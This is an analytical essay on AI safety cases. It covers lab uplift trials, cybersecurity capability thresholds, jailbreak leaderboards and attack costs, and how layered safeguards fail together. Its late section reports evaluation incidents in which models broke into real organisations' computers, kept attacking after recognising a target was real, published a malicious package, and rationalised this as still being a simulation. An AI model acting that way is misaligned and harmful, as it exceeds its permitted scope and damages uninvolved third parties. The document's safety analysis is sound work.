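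The models may still have helped, since the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing human cells, for instance, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence against a very large effect, but it is compatible with AI having had no effect or having doubled the success rate.

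The main comparison was weak because so few people finished. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With the numbers they actually got, they calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In other words, it would have missed a real doubling 64 per cent of the time. Someone who had thought it equally likely that the models doubled the odds and that they made no difference, and who learned only that the result was not statistically significant, should still think a doubling quite possible:

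0.5 × 0.64 ÷ (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5) ≈ 0.39

(This assumes there are no false positives, which is close enough here.) The actual counts would lower that figure further because the AI group did slightly worse, but a small trial can't bring it close to zero.

Elicitation was a problem too. The participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a model can comment on a photograph of a failed experiment. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues accept that more skilled users might have got more out of the same models, and warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

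In the molecular cloning task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and join them. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 56 appeared to have asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that the hands-on work was the difficulty. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that many people had requested several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Another four chose the right pieces but the wrong method of joining them. Only 29 made their last attempt with a combination that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on step may have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29) instead of 21 per cent (12 of 56).

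How long the trial's result will last depends on why the beginners failed. If they lacked manual skill, a better chatbot wouldn't help them much, and the finding might hold for years. If the chatbot gave them bad advice, the finding lasts only until the advice improves. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the 2025 models made, and that the newer models handle poorly written questions much better. They expect that a new trial could find a larger effect. But 17 of the 29 people who had a workable plan still failed, so better advice on choosing DNA would not remove every obstacle.

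### OpenAI's cyber designations

OpenAI's cybersecurity designations show that a wide margin below a capability level can last only months. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High in cybersecurity. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and, as a precaution, treated a new model as High in that field for the first time. By July, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it was applying the label to all three models in the GPT-5.6 family, including the cheapest. On 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at Critical, the level above High. A developer could have relied on the August claim for about six months, and OpenAI's models reached Critical about seven months after that.

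These dates record decisions, so they only roughly indicate when the capability appeared. OpenAI applied the High label in February as a precaution, so GPT-5.3-Codex may not have had the capability. A company usually becomes unable to defend an inability claim before anyone shows that it is false, so a cautious company will drop the claim early and an optimistic one may keep it too long. The dates also concern new models, so OpenAI's original claim about gpt-oss may still be true, though the evidence for it is more than a year old.

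### Testing again

A developer can reply that these problems matter little if it keeps the model's weights private. Clymer and colleagues propose that a safety case cover a fixed period, the "deployment window", and that a new assessment be required before the period is extended, just as regulators in other industries require companies to renew their certificates. When a new tool appears, the developer can rerun the tests with it and restrict or withdraw the model if the tool makes it dangerous.

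In a February post for METR (2026), one of the researchers behind the laboratory trial proposed running trials about every six months, separately from any release, and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run on each new model. Companies usually have a few weeks at most between finishing a model and releasing it, but the trial ran for eight weeks, during which other companies and the trial's own suppliers launched four new frontier models. The trial cost 1.9 million dollars, which is comparable to the cost of building a good written test, and adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are there. The greater obstacle is finding people who can run one, since this trial occupied a team of four for more than a year.

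The proposal applies only if the developer can meaningfully reverse the release. A company that hosts its own model can tighten the safeguards when a trial turns out badly, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. According to the post, this reasoning fails where the possible harm is too great to risk even briefly, or where the next trial is too far off. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity in about seven months, so a trial every six months would have produced one or perhaps two results in between.

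Re-testing doesn't help once someone has stolen the weights, or if the new tests miss the same thing as the old ones. A developer that finds a newly dangerous skill also needs safeguards it can put in place immediately. The post points out that the recent classifiers for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to build, and argues that companies should have such systems ready before a trial shows they need them. A developer that plans to rely on re-testing therefore has to build the safeguards while its inability claim is still true.

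OpenAI can keep testing gpt-oss, but it can't change the copies that other people have downloaded. A claim that an open model lacks a capability would have to allow for tools and training methods that nobody has invented yet. Wallace and colleagues tested their claim against the methods of mid-2025. They expected that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High. In that case, they expected developers to need ways to stop people from training a model towards certain tasks, and society to need better defences against biological and cyber attacks.

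## How safeguards fail, and what several layers add

A developer who can't show that a model lacks a dangerous skill has to rely on safeguards to keep people from using that skill. Like guards on a machine, AI safeguards need maintenance, and some users also want them to fail.

### Attackers who try again

Someone who wants a model's help with an attack can reword his request as often as he likes, so a small chance of success on each attempt can add up to a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attempt in 1,000 gets past a model's safeguards and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

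1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is about 2 per cent for 20 attempts and 63 per cent for 1,000. The result is the same whether one person makes 1,000 attempts or fifty people make twenty each.

Real attempts to get past a safeguard aren't independent. Someone who keeps sending the same blocked request gains little after the first try, so his chance of success may be well below 63 per cent. But an attacker who learns from his failures does better over time, and once he finds a method that works, he can share it with people who would never have found it themselves. By contrast, a machine guard's failure in one factory doesn't weaken the guards in others.

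Attackers can also choose which model to attack. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on four leading models in July 2026 for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They counted universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that worked more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one of five fields, four related to weapons and one to hacking. The cost estimates for the two stronger models come from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

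| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 attacks guided by experts | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | at least $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | at least $14,000 |

The zeros apply only to common attacks. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and they say passing their test doesn't guarantee security. Someone refused by Claude Fable 5 could also use Grok 4.5 instead, though it might be less capable. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of one model has the same drawback, so this isn't a reason to prefer inability claims.

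Safeguards also need upkeep, so a company that retrains its model has to test all of them again, including the ones it didn't mean to change. FAR.AI's expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four fields it found about as many in the newer model as in the older one, or more.

### How long current safeguards hold out

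Testers usually report the effort it takes to defeat a safeguard, which is hard to convert into the chance that a given attempt succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. When it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

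Seven hours is about one working day, which wouldn't put off a determined specialist. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer, and much of the concern about AI and biology is about novices. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours to find, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to beat than closed ones.

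AISI also found that more capable models were hardly better defended. Capability explained about a tenth of the differences in how well models resisted attacks in a public competition (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort companies put into their defences. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about the next, even from the same company, which may not give both models its best safeguards.

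The most detailed published tests of a single safeguard are of Anthropic's classifiers for weapons-related requests. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, though one person found a universal jailbreak for it in a public competition. It also increased computation by 23.7 per cent and made the model refuse more harmless requests. The newer version increases computation by about 1 per cent, which gives the company less reason to switch it off.

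*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the newer version by paid attackers, who spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. The one serious weakness they found took 30 hours to discover. An attack counted as serious if it drew answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. No attacker got all eight answers in that much detail.

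One success in 1,736 hours is impressive, though all the researchers worked for Anthropic. The evidence that each version improved on the last is weaker. Attackers found five serious weaknesses in an earlier two-stage version in 569,000 attempts. If the final version had been no better, they would have found 1.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 48 per cent of the time. The original version had 13 in 695,000 attempts, and if the final version had been no better than that, they would still have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time.

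More worryingly, a footnote in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues reports that experts outside the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a good deal of effort. The paid attackers had found none for this version either, so their failure was misleading about what the best attackers could do. Safeguard tests have the same weakness as capability tests, because in both cases the evidence is that somebody tried and failed.

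Getting past a safeguard can also make the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of the kind that had beaten the original classifiers, the model's score on difficult science questions fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other. They expect attackers to find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

Companies combine classifiers with other safeguards. OpenAI, for example, also trains its models to refuse harmful requests and checks for misuse afterwards. On OpenAI's own hacking-related jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test. The two tests used different attacks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the other layers stopped much of what the model itself would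 have answered.

### Two layers and a shared cause

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has two safeguards and each fails to stop 3 per cent of attacks. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.09 per cent of attacks (0.03 × 0.03), or about one in 1,100. This reduction is the main attraction of defence in depth.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that defeats the other as well. Perhaps the company trained both on the same examples, so neither recognises a new kind of request. The shared cause defeats both in 0.3 per cent of attacks, and each also fails about 2.7 per cent of the time for reasons of its own. The chance that both fail is then

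0.003 + 0.027 × 0.027 ≈ 0.0037, or 0.37 per cent.

This is four times the independent figure, and the shared cause accounts for about four fifths of it. Adding a third safeguard with the same blind spot would reduce the chance only to about 0.30 per cent, and adding more of that kind could not reduce it below that. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, also notes that a small common cause can dominate the combined failure rate of two protective barriers. It recommends barriers that use different technologies, measure different physical quantities or have separate power supplies.

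The assumption that only a tenth of failures share a cause may be too optimistic. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven defences on one open-weight model, in which the researchers could measure how often the defences failed together for 15 of the 21 possible pairs. The correlation between failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the defences always fail together, ranged from 0.30 to 0.75, compared with about 0.10 in the invented example. Two safeguards that each fail 3 per cent of the time would fail together about 1 per cent of the time at a correlation of 0.30, but 2.3 per cent of the time at 0.75, where the second safeguard would add very little.

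Most of that correlation disappeared among attacks of similar difficulty. The defences seem to have failed together mainly because some attacks were hard for all of them to stop, rather than because they shared a particular flaw. This helps engineers looking for the cause, but an attacker who can choose his attacks will choose the ones that are hard for every defence.

Long before language models, Knight and Leveson asked programmers to write separate programs for the same task, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes on the hardest parts of a task, and reports a comparable result for AI. Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement that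 independent failures would have given.

This is a reason for caution about the watchdog arrangement, in which one model checks another, if both models come from the same company and learned from much the same text. Safeguards that work in different ways should do better. Cunningham and colleagues paired a probe, which reads the model's internal activity as it writes, with a classifier that reads the conversation. The errors of these two were more independent than those of two conversation classifiers, and the combination stopped more attacks while using less compute.

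*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that AI safety, like nuclear safety, needs several layers because no single technique is reliable enough. Multiplying the failure rates of separate layers usually underestimates how often the combined system fails, so the benefit has to be measured on the whole system. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers test their mitigations separately and together, partly because mitigations that work well alone can create new weaknesses when combined.

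### A mistake in Anthropic's tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the computers of real organisations during safety tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were trying to find hidden strings of text in practice systems run by Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic believed the test machines had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

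After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a sealed test, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six, the earliest from April, in which a model had got into real systems. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and it didn't stop after recognising that the company was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped once it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the test.

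Isolating a machine from the internet is an engineering control, which the workplace hierarchy ranks above procedures. But whether the machines were isolated depended on what two companies had told each other, and nobody checked, so the control was only as reliable as the procedure for setting it up.

The misunderstanding that left the network open also weakened a second layer, the models' safety training, which might have stopped them from attacking strangers. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, so they mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. At one point Mythos 5 considered that publishing the package might be a real attack, then reasoned that it was still in a simulation.

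Anthropic had switched off its usual classifiers and monitoring for these tests to measure what the models could do without them. It says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, which is plausible, but these runs did not test that. To get evidence for an inability claim, a developer has to test the model with its safeguards off, so it has to rely on another safeguard, the isolation of the test, before it knows what the model can do.

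### Comparing the chances of failure

An inability claim can be wrong, but if it is right it holds against every attacker, whereas a safeguard claim gets weaker with each new attempt. Suppose that two layers let 0.37 per cent of attempts through, as in the example with a shared cause, and that the attempts are independent.

| Attempts by all attackers together | Chance that at least one gets past both layers |
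|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 3.6% |
| 50 | 17% |
| 100 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

In the earlier invented example, after a negative capability test, the chance that the model still had the dangerous skill was 17 per cent if the developer had begun with even odds, and 2 per cent if she had begun at 10 per cent. The safeguards are less likely to fail than the claim that the model lacks the skill is to be false only until attackers have made about 50 attempts in the first case, or about five in the second.

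The inability claim is therefore stronger when the model is far below the dangerous level, when many people are likely to attack it, or when the developer might lose control of the weights. The safeguard claim is stronger when the model is close to the threshold, so that a negative test is weak evidence of inability, and only a few people can make serious attempts. A developer can limit how many people can make such attempts by restricting access. While the total chance of a successful attack is small, halving the number of attempts reduces it about as much as halving the rate at which they succeed.

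These comparisons are too harsh on inability claims because they treat a false one as leading straight to harm, when someone still has to misuse the model. They also leave out what a developer can do after a failure.

### Noticing a failure and repairing it

A safeguard can produce evidence that someone is attacking it. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, as before, and the developer detects one failed attempt in ten and closes the account. The attacker's chance of success with any one account is then about 1 per cent, however many attempts he makes. He would need about 100 accounts for a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so the developer's checks on who can open an account also help stop him.

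A developer that hosts its own model can also repair a weakness for every user at once. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and on 12 June the US government restricted it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. The AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that users got the model back on 1 July, after the jailbreak had been dealt with. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks later and found no universal jailbreak for hacking, though its attacks may not have resembled the one that led to the restriction. Ordinary customers went without the model for the 19 days the repair took.

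Sharing a successful attack can also work against attackers, because developers read the same forums. Timm and colleagues expected providers to have blocked the exact wording of widely shared attacks, so they adapted the ideas behind them. Many of the adapted attacks still worked on the two weaker models. OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds to check that old weaknesses haven't come back.

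None of this helps if nobody notices the problem. Anthropic's earliest incident was in April, but the company found it only in late July, when another company's disclosure led it to look. The two affected organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything. Monitoring the test runs as they happened would probably have revealed the open connection sooner. In August, AISI reported an incident in which AI agents with internet access acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that after the incident it paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work around the start of October.

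Repair also comes too late for irreversible harm. If one successful request gave someone the last piece of information needed for a weapon, fixing the classifier the next day would protect only against later attackers. Repairs don't reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. AISI thinks that strong safeguards on the most capable models can at least delay when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, which gives others time to prepare.

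### When an inability judgement was wrong

Safeguards can also limit the damage when a developer underestimates its model. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

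AISI was predicting how hard its test would be, not making a safety claim. The test was easier than an attack on a well-defended company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network had no human defenders and that one standard Windows protection was off. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Still, a developer who relied on the same judgement to release a model without safeguards would have had no other protection. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, and the public versions have guardrails against cyberattacks.

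The value of this second line of protection can be estimated like that of a second layer. If there is a 17 per cent chance that the model has the dangerous skill, and an invented 30 per cent chance that attackers get past its safeguards in a year, the chance that they can use the skill is 0.17 × 0.30, or about 5 per cent. But the two failures may share a cause. A developer who is sure that a model can't do something has little reason to build safeguards against it. AISI also warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if the programs monitoring it haven't kept up, so the same underestimate could weaken both lines of protection. The real chance would then be between 5 and 17 per cent.
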